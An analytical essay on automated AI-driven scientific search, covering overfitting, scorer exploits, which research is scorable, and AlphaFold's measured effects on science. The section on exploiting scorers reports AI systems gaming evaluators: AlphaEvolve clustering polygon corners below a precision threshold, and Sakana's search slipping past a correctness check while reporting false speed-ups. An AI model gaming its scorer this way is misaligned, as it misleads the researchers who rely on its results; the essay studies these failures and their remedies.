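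The aerial images are the most doubtful case. Aygün and colleagues used 80 per cent of the images for training and 20 per cent for testing, and write that "for each experiment" they checked performance on the 420 test images. They describe no third set for comparing candidates. If the search scored its candidates on those 420 images, they were validation data, and the reported scores are too high. The search may instead have scored them on part of the training images. The scores don't show which images it used, because the published search reached 0.815, close to the 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 that the paper reports for its three best programs.

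Selection alone probably doesn't explain ERA's lead of about four to six points over the best earlier method in the comparison, which scored 0.762. If the part of the error that differed between candidates had a standard deviation of half a point, choosing the best of 1,000 would inflate the score by about 1.6 points. That is well short of the lead, but it is most of the 2.2 points that the published search gained after its first 102 candidates, so the late gains are much less certain than the early ones.

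The Kaggle results come from public leaderboards, and the team had tuned ERA on the same contests, so the results are not a held-out test.

### Three ways to exploit a scorer

Overfitting happens even when the scorer works as intended. A program that exploits the scorer can get the same score on every run, even though that score isn't evidence that it solves the problem.

In mathematics trials by Georgiev and colleagues, one problem was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The scorer treated two distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost exactly the same place, so their distances differed by too little for the scorer to detect. Anyone who looked at the points could see that this did not solve the problem, and the team had to write stricter scorers.

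In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that an automated search had made common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders ran some of the published code and found that one program, reported to be about 150 times as fast, was about three times slower. It seemed to be reading the correct result that a reference program had left in memory. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. It apologised and withdrew the affected claims.

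*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that had to improve a program that processes recordings of Quran recitation. After each attempt, a report of the failures included the identifiers of the right answers, so an agent could raise its score by writing those answers into the program. The experimenters recognised that a higher score could mean either a better algorithm or one that had memorised more of the test.

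People caught these problems by looking at something other than the score. Mathematicians examined a construction, engineers ran the code on their own machines, and experimenters considered what their error report revealed. Sakana had already published its results before anyone caught the problem.

### Can people read the winning code?

One of the ERA referees warned that the search might exploit its scorer. The authors agreed that this can happen and said that a person must examine the code to make sure its score is deserved, as they had done for the examples in the paper. Another referee objected that people may be able to inspect such programs and still find them hard to understand or validate. The authors answered that every line can be read, and that language models are good at explaining code and at designing tests that remove one part to see what it contributes.

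The reading time depends on which programs people read. The single-cell study produced about 54,500 candidates in its 109 searches. At two hours each, reading them all would take one person more than 50 working years. Reading only the best program for each of the 87 methods would take 174 hours, or a little over four weeks. People who read only the best program can therefore keep up with longer searches, because a search of 5,000 candidates still has only one best program. More searches are harder to keep up with, and cheap search encourages people to run more of them.

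If the top-scoring program exploits a flaw in the scorer, many of the runners-up will have inherited the same exploit, because ERA builds on high-scoring programs. There may be no good program further down the list that works without it. In that case, the team would have to repair the scorer and run the search again.

Careful readers can also miss what a program actually does. Aygün and colleagues first described one of the 14 strategies that beat the COVID-19 ensemble as a complex neural network that modelled the links between states. A manual inspection reported in the published version found that the program used a simpler standard method instead of following that plan. Its score may have been valid, but the explanation of its success was wrong. In the same inspection, a program was rated as faithful to its plan even though it made only mock requests for the outside data it was supposed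 to use.

Sakana's case would have been even harder to catch by reading the code, because a program that retrieves a result left in memory may look harmless to someone who doesn't know how the evaluation code manages memory. Reading the code also does little to catch overfitting, because a setting that scored well by luck looks as sensible as one that is actually better.

### Comparing the remedies

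No single remedy deals with both failures in every field.

| Remedy | Against overfitting | Against exploiting the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data, used once | Removes the inflation | Works only if the trick depends on the old data |
| Hidden tests | Help, but wear out with reuse | Stop programs from copying answers, but not from using other flaws |
| Exact arithmetic | No help with noisy data | Closes loopholes that depend on rounding |
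| Formal proof | Makes sampling unnecessary | Closes nearly all loopholes if the statement is right |

Testing on fresh data is the best way to correct for overfitting. If a team tests one winner once on new data, selection doesn't inflate its score, and the only remaining uncertainty is the ordinary standard error. But if the team tests 87 winners and reports the best, selection inflates the score again. New data would not have exposed Sakana's program, though, because it could have reused the correct result for any new input.

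Hidden tests are a practical second best when fresh data are scarce. The second study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* used a fixed split of 151 items for the search and 107 for the test, and removed the answers from the failure report. The experimenters told the agents that a hidden test existed and that memorising would not help. They ran the final scoring themselves and wrote down beforehand which agent they expected to show the larger drop in score. AIRA2 scores in a separate container for the same purpose. Neither arrangement helps if the hidden scorer has the same flaw as the visible one.

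Exact arithmetic would have stopped the trick with the polygon. A scorer that accepts distances agreeing to within a billionth will pass corners that are a trillionth apart. With whole numbers or fractions, the scorer can require exact equality. Where exact values are impractical, interval arithmetic gives a range certain to contain each value, and the scorer can use the worst end of that range. This is slower than ordinary arithmetic and is no use for data that contain measurement errors.

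**Formal proof** is the strongest safeguard, but it needs a goal that someone can state exactly. It prevents a search from succeeding by luck or rounding, although the search could still prove a statement that doesn't mean what people think it means. For this reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities began with the wording of the theorem when they certified the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People can also prove that some programs always give the right output, but not that a forecast of next month's admissions will be accurate.

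The rebuilding test of Bertran and colleagues could be a useful addition where proof is impossible. A laboratory could give a short description of its winning program to a fresh agent, or to a colleague, and see whether the gain returns. The test flagged every checkpoint where an agent had overfitted to the validation data and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others. It may also expose some tricks that depend on the scorer, because an honest summary of the method would leave them out. But a few complicated methods may need a long description, so failing the test is a reason to investigate rather than proof that something is wrong.

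## The limits of scorability

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that already had a score, but whole fields can accelerate only if such tasks make up much of their work. As part of their argument, Aygün and colleagues write that almost every sub-field of science now relies on software and that, in their experience, much of it is empirical software. They are probably right about the software, but a field can use it everywhere and still do most of its work in other ways. For example, a geologist may use a fitted model to date a rock and then spend months arguing about what the date means.

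A proper count would require checking, for a random sample of papers, whether a program could have scored each paper's main result. The ERA paper has no such count. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, provides a related figure. Of 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent, that used AI methods. Most of these methods work by improving a measurable fit, so most of the papers that used them probably contain a scorable task.

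This is a poor estimate of the total, though. It leaves out empirical software that isn't AI, such as the quantum-mechanical calculations used in materials science. It also averages over 45 years in which the share of AI papers grew between 11-fold and 52-fold, depending on the discipline. A paper that contains one scorable task may still depend mainly on work that can't be scored. The premise is a plausible guess for some fields, but nobody has shown it for science in general.

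### What a machine could score at each stage

*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) found that automation had mostly been confined to tasks with clear objectives. It names four obstacles: inputs that a machine can't easily obtain or trust, too many possibilities to compute, delicate physical work, and goals that nobody can turn into a well-defined objective. Only the last is directly about scoring, but any of the others can make a score unusable in practice.

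| Part of research | A possible score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Expected reduction in uncertainty | Whether the answer is worth having |
| Forming a concept | How much it simplifies a description of the data | Uses that nobody has thought of yet |
| Explaining a mechanism | Accuracy of predictions in new conditions | Other mechanisms that predict the same thing |
| Inferring a cause | Accuracy in predicting what an intervention does | Interventions that nobody can carry out |
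| Designing an experiment | Expected information about rival theories | Theories that nobody has proposed |
| Judging importance | Citations | Value that appears late or outside journals |

Reasonable criteria for choosing a question can conflict. DeBardeleben notes that the most informative experiment may not be the most urgent, and that a rare but serious event may deserve study even if each study teaches little. A program can combine such criteria into one number only after someone has decided how to weight them. The ERA team told the referees that its tool should help scientists get to the question faster but doesn't cover all of scientific reasoning.

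The obvious scores for concepts can mislead. DeBardeleben describes a system, studied by Pal and colleagues, that built a network of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. A score that counted distinct concepts would have kept rising, even though after a few hundred rounds the new concepts no longer took the network farther from its starting point.

Causal claims are hard to score because a model can predict accurately without identifying causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but pushing its needle down won't cause one. To score a causal claim, someone has to intervene or find a natural event that acts as an intervention. In the *Peer Review File*, the ERA team says its system quickly solved a long-standing problem about how air traffic affects how much sunlight is reflected back to space. The team had not yet published that work, so the referees could not judge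 how it had scored the causal claim.

Experimental design has the best-developed scores. In *Bayesian optimal experimental design*, a program rates each possible experiment by how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment on which they make opposite, definite predictions will show which is right, so it scores one bit of information. An experiment on which they agree scores zero. But if both theories are wrong, the experiment that scores zero may be the one that shows they are wrong.

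Musslick and colleagues report this problem in simulation studies, where choosing conditions at random worked better than choosing them by theory. They add that these methods search only among manipulations someone has already defined, whereas new lines of research often need a new kind.

### A hard case: the moving Earth

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth travels round the Sun. For about 1,400 years astronomers had used Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun and planets move round a stationary Earth.

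The obvious score, how accurately each system predicted the positions of the planets, would have given Copernicus no clear advantage, because tables based on his system were about as accurate as the old ones. Including the stars would have counted against him. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Counting the circles in each system would not have settled the matter either, since Copernicus also needed many small ones.

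A score that penalised a theory for each coincidence it assumed would have favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy at once. In Ptolemy's system, the motion of each of the five known planets includes a part synchronised with the Sun, which the astronomer has to add separately for each planet. In Copernicus's system, the Earth's motion produces all five parts.

But someone had to notice the coincidence before writing that score, and noticing it was a large part of the argument for the theory. The score would also have failed to distinguish Copernicus's system from the one Tycho Brahe proposed later in the century, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Brahe's system removes the same coincidence and can give the same planetary positions.

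The Sun-centred system became clearly more accurate only after Johannes Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses and published much better tables in 1627. In the 84 years between Copernicus's book and those tables, a search that scored predictions of both planets and stars would have given little reason to develop Copernicus's idea.

Other theory changes would have been easier to score. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general relativity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century, that Newton's theory had left unexplained. Statisticians now have general scores that penalise adjustable settings, which might have helped Copernicus. But these scores can compare theories only after someone has written them down, and they would not have made up for astronomers' failure to detect the shift in the stars that his theory predicted.

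### Inventing a score for a formula

A defender of the ubiquity premise can reply that scientists can invent scores where none exist. The ERA team's best example is the search for a formula for the radiation from cosmic strings. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes the first results, and *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2026) develops them further.

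The power radiated at each frequency depends on an integral over a sphere. It has two inputs: a whole number N, which labels the frequency, and an angle α, which describes the shape of the string. The function being integrated is a product of two copies of

**f(t) = (1 − (−1)^N cos(Nπt)) / (1 − t²)**

each with its own value of t. The denominator is zero at t = 1 and t = −1, which makes standard methods unstable. A careful numerical calculation can still give the answer for particular values of N and α, but physicists wanted a formula for all of them. Earlier attempts had produced only approximations for large N or partial solutions for odd N.

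The search went as follows:

1. The language model proposed a mathematical expression and wrote a Python function to evaluate it.
2. The system compared the function's output with a high-precision numerical calculation at random values of the inputs.
3. If the two disagreed or the code failed, the system put the size of the error or the failure message into the model's next prompt.
4. Once a method worked, the researchers told the model not to use it again and to find another.

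The search tried about 600 candidates, and the numerical check eliminated more than 80 per cent of them. The search produced six methods. Three start from a power series and become inaccurate for large N because they subtract huge, nearly equal numbers. The most successful method writes f(t) as a sum of *Gegenbauer polynomials*, a family of functions whose natural weighting, 1 − t², cancels the troublesome denominator.

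The Gegenbauer method gave exact coefficients, but each one was an infinite sum, and a check of numerical agreement does not favor shorter formulas. A researcher therefore asked a larger model to verify and simplify the results. The model found and corrected an error in another of the six methods, then showed that this method was equivalent to the Gegenbauer method and reduced each coefficient to a finite expression. The integral is still an infinite sum, but its terms are now easy to calculate. Brenner and colleagues describe this stage as a handoff between a person and an AI rather than a fully autonomous process.

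This kind of score should work wherever people can calculate an answer case by case but lack a general rule, which probably includes much of mathematical physics. The score doesn't help find the problem, which physicists had already stated here as a precise integral. One referee objected that the ERA paper left scoring to the user without explaining how to do it. The authors conceded that they had skipped this step, and now say that inventing a score takes scientific creativity.

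### When the score favours the wrong mechanism

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated larval zebrafish that watches moving stripes and swims in response. A model's score was easy to calculate, but the score alone could not identify the right explanation. The researchers knew every connection in the simulated neural circuit, so they could check whether a model had found the true mechanism. With a real fish, they could have checked only the model's predictions.

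The researchers recorded the activity of 36 neural units while the fish watched four patterns of motion. The search used three of the patterns and scored each model by its average error in predicting the activity. The researchers kept the fourth pattern for a final test.

They first tried the circuit's true equations on the same task. With the fish's visual input, the equations predicted the activity almost perfectly. Without that input, the equations did worse than a crude model that predicted no change in activity, because the true circuit goes quiet when it receives no input. A search that selected for the best score on that version of the task would therefore have rejected the true equations.

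All the later searches included the visual input. The best model from an unconstrained search had almost ten times less error than established forecasting methods, but only on patterns like those it had trained on. Its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern. The model relied on connections the circuit doesn't have, between neurons in one group, and largely missed the signals arriving from an earlier group.

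The researchers then added a wiring diagram to the prompt, listing which connections exist but not their strength or whether they excite or inhibit. The score stayed the same. This time the best model recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two groups and the relative strengths. Its error in estimating how the neurons affect one another was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained model's, and it was far more accurate on the fourth pattern.

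So the improvement came from knowledge the researchers supplied, while the score measured the same thing as before. Lueckmann and colleagues also recommend judging models mainly on unfamiliar patterns. That would catch many shortcuts, but if a search used those patterns in its score, the researchers would need another set for the final test. Real brains are harder because researchers observe them only partly, and nobody has the true equations to compare with the winning model.

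### Four ways to make more of science scorable

**Simulators** can produce as much data as a search needs, with the right answer attached, but that answer is right only inside the simulation. If the designers of the virtual fish left out something that matters in real fish, no score computed from the simulation will reveal the omission. DeBardeleben points out that a simulator's reliability depends on measurements of the world, so those measurements become more valuable as people run more simulations.

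**Language models as judges** could score almost anything people can put into words, including novelty and importance, but so far they are unreliable. In work that DeBardeleben cites on ranking scientific hypotheses, a score based on a model's confidence did better than a model told to act as judge, but was still far from reliable. The test also used published hypotheses, so it may not show how well judges handle new ones.

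Google's AI co-scientist ranks its hypotheses by having AI agents debate them, but its weak record in the single-cell tests gives little reason to trust the ranking. Adding more judges may not help much if the models share training data and make the same mistakes. A search that maximised a judge's approval would also select for those mistakes.

**Formalised mathematics** is far more reliable, but a proof checker rejects a flawed proof even if it contains a good idea. Woodruff and colleagues include an example from Benjamin Przybocki and Bernardo Subercaseaux, who study how to break a network into simple pieces at the lowest total cost. The best known upper limit on the cost had a leading constant of ½, and they asked a model whether it could be lower. The model's proof gave one quantity as 0.31966 when the true value is about 0.13933, and its central lemma was false as stated. But the proof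 also contained an observation that the two mathematicians had missed, and they used it to prove a limit with a constant of 0.4999.

Automated laboratories can use a real measurement as the score. Musslick and colleagues describe Adam, a robot that planned and ran its own experiments on yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but not which genes produced them, and Adam identified some of the genes. Results in materials science are more mixed, as shown by the dispute over whether A-Lab's compounds were new.

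According to DeBardeleben, such laboratories are most useful where people can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments, and much less useful for field campaigns or one-off observations. The score is also limited to what the instruments measure. Tests run by Adam's successor, Eve, indicated that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, might help against malaria, but laboratory screening can't show that a compound cures patients. Each measurement also takes time, which limits how many candidates a search can try.

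### Does research drift towards what machines can score?

Scientists may also make their fields more scorable by moving to different problems. Hao and colleagues found something similar for AI use in general. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of topics.

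To measure this range, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. Batches of AI papers were typically 4.63 per cent narrower than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of the 200-plus sub-fields. Scientists also engaged with one another 22 per cent less around AI research.

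Data availability seems to be a major reason. Scientists used AI more in areas with plenty of data, whereas a topic's funding priority and earlier impact had almost no relation to how much they used it. Automated search also needs data, so it could well push research toward the same areas.

The finding is less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63 per cent, but the figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers were under 1 per cent of the total, so science as a whole can hardly have narrowed by that much. A young technique may also cover fewer topics because few people have adapted it yet. Most of the evidence comes from older kinds of machine learning, though the early results for generative AI look similar.

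*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reaches a more favourable result, finding that research using AI is more novel and more cited on all the study's main measures. The results depend a lot on how scientists use AI, and research that adapts it to a field's own problems introduces especially many new objects of study. The two studies are compatible, because a paper can combine ideas in a new way and still be about the same data-rich topic as many others.

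A drift of this kind would make the ubiquity premise truer over time, but it would also change the value of the acceleration. If epidemiologists moved from field investigations to forecasting, more of epidemiology would be scorable and the field might well produce more, but epidemiologists would learn less about what only field investigations can uncover.

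## What sets a field's pace once search is cheap

The last premise of the argument is that scorable work limits a field's pace. Speeding up one step of a project saves only the time that the step used to take. Amdahl's formula, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

**Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the step used to take, and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

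| Share of time (p) | Step 10 times faster | Step 100 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a step takes 90 per cent of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its former time, which makes it about 9.2 times as fast. If the step took no time at all, the project would still be only ten times as fast.

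### How much of science is writing software?

The ERA team's figure of 30 per cent comes from *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (Hannay, Langtangen and colleagues, 2009), an online survey from late 2008 with 1,972 usable responses. On average, the scientists said they spent about 30 per cent of their working time developing scientific software and about 40 per cent using it. Removing all the development time would give the 1.43-fold limit in the table. Removing the time spent using software as well would raise the limit to 3.3-fold, but search can't remove all of that time because someone still has to study the results.

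Even 30 per cent may be too high for science as a whole. People chose whether to answer the survey, and about a fifth of the respondents were programmers. Wilson (2009), one of the survey's authors, thought the respondents probably used computers more than the average scientist. But more than half said they spent more time developing software than ten years earlier, so the share may have kept growing after 2008.

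Working hours are also a poor measure of delay. If a student writes the analysis code while the laboratory waits for samples, faster coding frees the student's time but doesn't produce the result any sooner. But when ten people are waiting for one person's code, that person's working hours greatly understate the delay.

### When fixed shares mislead

Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same projects. The ERA team expects them to do different ones, because slow programming now stops scientists from trying most alternatives. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected to Amdahl on similar grounds in 1988, arguing that people with faster computers tend to run bigger problems. If scientists kept spending 30 per cent of their time on software but got 100 times as much done in each of those hours, they would do 0.7 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7 times as much work in total.

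But much of that extra work would be more attempts at the same tasks, which bring diminishing returns. In the earlier simple model of score validity, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raised the winner's quality by only about half, even when the score measured quality perfectly. So the gain in progress is probably far below 30.7, though it could be well above 1.43 if some of the new projects open up questions nobody could study before.

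Neither formula can predict which projects scientists will choose, so it helps to look at a field where a scorable task now requires few resources.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Laboratories have published about 130,000 unique structures since the early 1970s, covering less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

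In 1994 computational biologists started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years. Entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the test data is held out. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, the scorer lays the predicted structure over the real one, finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. The contest's assessors treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

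Until 2016 the winning team's average rarely exceeded 40. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold system averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), DeepMind's own review, says AlphaFold2 passed 90 on most targets. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it had published more than 200 million.

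People designed AlphaFold2 and trained it on known structures, so its success isn't evidence for the kind of automated search ERA does. But it gave biologists a free structure prediction for almost every known protein, and anyone can now check how much the rest of biology sped up.

### About as many experiments as before

Hill and Stein counted new entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, from 2017 to early 2024. The rate hardly changed after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, although it should have fallen if predictions could replace experiments. Laboratories weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60 per cent of the entries near the end of the period used data collected after the release.

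Hill and Stein offer several reasons. Structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. AlphaFold's predictions also contain errors. Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 structures and found that about 10 per cent of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. And AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a researcher may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

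Scientists did use the predictions to make experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the pattern to the structure. This step is much easier if they can start from a similar structure, a technique called molecular replacement. Before 2021, someone had to have solved a similar protein already. Proteins with a known relative were about 40 percentage points more likely to be solved this way than proteins without one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points, because scientists could start from an AlphaFold prediction instead.

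Researchers who adopted AlphaFold seem to have produced more. In *AI in Science* (2025), Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers whose work built on AlphaFold2 with others in structural biology. The adopters submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. By Amdahl's formula, removing a step that took about 2.4 per cent of their time would produce the same 2.5 per cent gain.

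If AlphaFold caused the adopters' rise in structures, that rise is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's nearly flat total. The adopters may already have been on course to produce more, a possibility Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out. The Innovation Growth Lab carried out their study as an independent assessment, with support from Google DeepMind.

### Did research move into new territory?

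AlphaFold could have changed what scientists study even with a flat total. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence. They estimate that for fully covered proteins, AlphaFold2's release raised experimental entries by 41 per cent, and further entries on proteins that already had a structure by 64 per cent. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase. Laboratories produced more structures of known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer with a completely new fold.

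*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion from 245,396 experimental structures. The study of novel proteins had been declining for years, and the decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, mainly in studies that cited it and for proteins with confident predictions. Some of the disagreement may come from the studies' different comparisons, since the share of work on novel proteins can stop falling over time even if, among proteins with good predictions, most new work goes to familiar ones.

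Hill and Stein also studied papers outside structural biology, on what proteins do, how they cause disease and how they interact. Their sample had 546,646 proteins, of which about 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. A prediction added little for those proteins, so they serve as a comparison group. After AlphaFold2's release, research on previously unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on solved ones, and the estimates for 2024 alone were 35 to 40 per cent.

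For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory, studying fertilisation in zebrafish, knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of another protein, Tmem81, led the team to propose that three sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer. The team then ran experiments to confirm the idea.

The effect may be smaller than the estimate suggests, for two reasons. First, the estimate is relative, so some of it may reflect scientists moving away from solved proteins rather than doing more research overall. Second, only about 2 per cent of protein papers cited one of the main AlphaFold papers by 2024. That seems low if AlphaFold caused a rise of a third or more, unless many researchers used its predictions without citing them. However, papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than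 the others, which suggests it had some effect.

### From structures to drugs

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so many people expected AlphaFold to speed up drug development. New medicines would take too long to appear, so Hill and Stein looked for a change in early laboratory tests. They used ChEMBL, a public database that records how strongly particular compounds bind to particular proteins. They found no significant shift in testing towards proteins with previously unsolved structures in the three years after AlphaFold's release. But the estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private.

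Hill and Stein think the explanation is probably that scientists don't yet know enough about what the proteins with newly predicted structures do. Before a company tests thousands of compounds against a protein, it wants evidence from cells and animals that the protein matters in a disease. Hill and Stein doubt that laboratories had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting, because an estimated 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them.

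On this account, the lack of known structures held back basic research on these proteins, but it was only one of several obstacles to developing drugs. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that papers building on AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as ordinary structural biology papers, but that researchers who used it saw no significant increase in clinical citations to their work as a whole.

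New drugs still need human trials, and predicting a protein's shape does not shorten them. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and AI removes two years of laboratory work. Development would then be 1.2 times as fast, however quickly the AI worked.

### Too many papers to judge

Theoretical computer scientists don't have to wait for cells or patients, but they still have to review one another's papers. STOC, a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* contained 1,665.

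In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require an author to explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The rules treat an author's understanding as worth checking separately, since a correct proof no longer guarantees it. Hiring committees face the same problem. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty has urged them to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

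A surge in submissions can lower the share of good papers in a conference's programme even if reviewers stay as careful as before. Suppose that 200 of 800 submissions are good, and that reviewers accept 80 per cent of good papers and 10 per cent of weak ones. They accept 160 good papers and 60 weak ones, so 73 per cent of the programme is good. If 865 more papers arrive, all weak, reviewers still accept 160 good papers but now accept about 146 weak ones, and the good share falls to 52 per cent. Nobody yet knows how many of STOC's extra submissions are weak, and some may be excellent.

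Mathematics has a similar backlog. DeBardeleben cites the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October to argue that candidate results now appear faster than mathematicians can formalise, review, correct and absorb them. Even when Lean has checked a proof, mathematicians still have to work out whether the result matters and why it is true.

### How economists model bottlenecks

Economists describe the same problem with a quantity called the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A standard model, written in the notation of Amdahl's formula, is:

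**Overall gain = (1 − p + p × s^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ**

Here σ is the elasticity, *p* is the weight of the tasks that AI speeds up, and *s* is how much more of them gets done. With σ = 0.5, this is Amdahl's formula.

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain when p = 0.3 and s = 100 | Gain when p = 0.9 and s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl) | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 63 |
| 2 | 14 | 83 |

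If the elasticity is below 1, the gain has a ceiling however large *s* becomes, because the slow tasks are essential. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling, since enough fast work can make up for the slow work. A simulation that replaces most experiments would raise the elasticity, but the elasticity would stay low if every simulated result needed an experiment to confirm it.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use models of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) to argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Their models can also produce explosive growth if machines take over every task needed to produce ideas, because then no slow human step remains. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI will do all of research or only nearly all of it.

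Nobody has measured the elasticity for science as a whole, and it probably differs between fields and between stages of research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model research as a series of stages and find that AI helps some much more than others. It is strong at design, where they place AlphaFold, and weaker at generating questions. The AlphaFold studies suggest that predictions and experiments have mostly complemented each other so far, which points to a low elasticity.

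### Could AI slow science down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, while measures of progress have stayed flat or fallen. If producing papers isn't the bottleneck, producing them faster won't speed up progress and may even slow it.

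They also worry about errors and about understanding. In 2023 they catalogued mistakes affecting 294 papers that used machine learning, across 17 fields. Many of the mistakes involved leaked test data. The danger for understanding is that good predictions can let scientists keep a mistaken theory for longer, as astronomers did when they kept adding circles to Earth-centred models.

Some of the evidence fits their argument. STOC's submissions have doubled. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) write that AI is putting "unprecedented pressure" on peer review, and they mention an article in a peer-reviewed materials science journal that began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Mohnen and Gans's findings suggest a slower harm. If laboratories stop determining the structures of unfamiliar proteins,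 later AI systems will have less experimental data to learn from.

But the AlphaFold studies don't show a slowdown. Experiments continued at the same rate, and research on neglected proteins grew relative to research on other proteins. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for work that is easy to produce and slow to judge than for AlphaFold's predictions, which come with confidence scores and which laboratories can test.

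### Removing the bottlenecks in turn

Others expect abundant AI labour to work on each bottleneck as it appears. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop, in which AI systems help build more and better AI systems, which then automate more research. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that the slow share of the work stays fixed, because AI could also review papers, plan experiments and design better instruments.

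In mathematics, proof checkers have already made it possible to certify the Riemann hypothesis proof within a day. Labour is also becoming plentiful. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday.

DeBardeleben accepts that AI will reduce the work of reviewing and choosing experiments, but argues that reasoning can't substitute for measurements nobody has made, or for accountability in decisions such as whether to accept the risk of a new treatment. Once reasoning takes less work, the shortage would shift to laboratory time, trustworthy evidence and accountable institutions.

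Physical bottlenecks can also be eased, though often with new equipment. Musslick and colleagues call data collection a significant bottleneck and count automated tools for it, such as weather stations, glucose monitors and online experiments, among the most important innovations for speeding up science. They also describe WormBot-AI, a robotic system that can test thousands of treatments a year for their effect on worm lifespan. It saves time by testing many worms at once, but each worm still has to live out its life, and a similar study in people would take decades.

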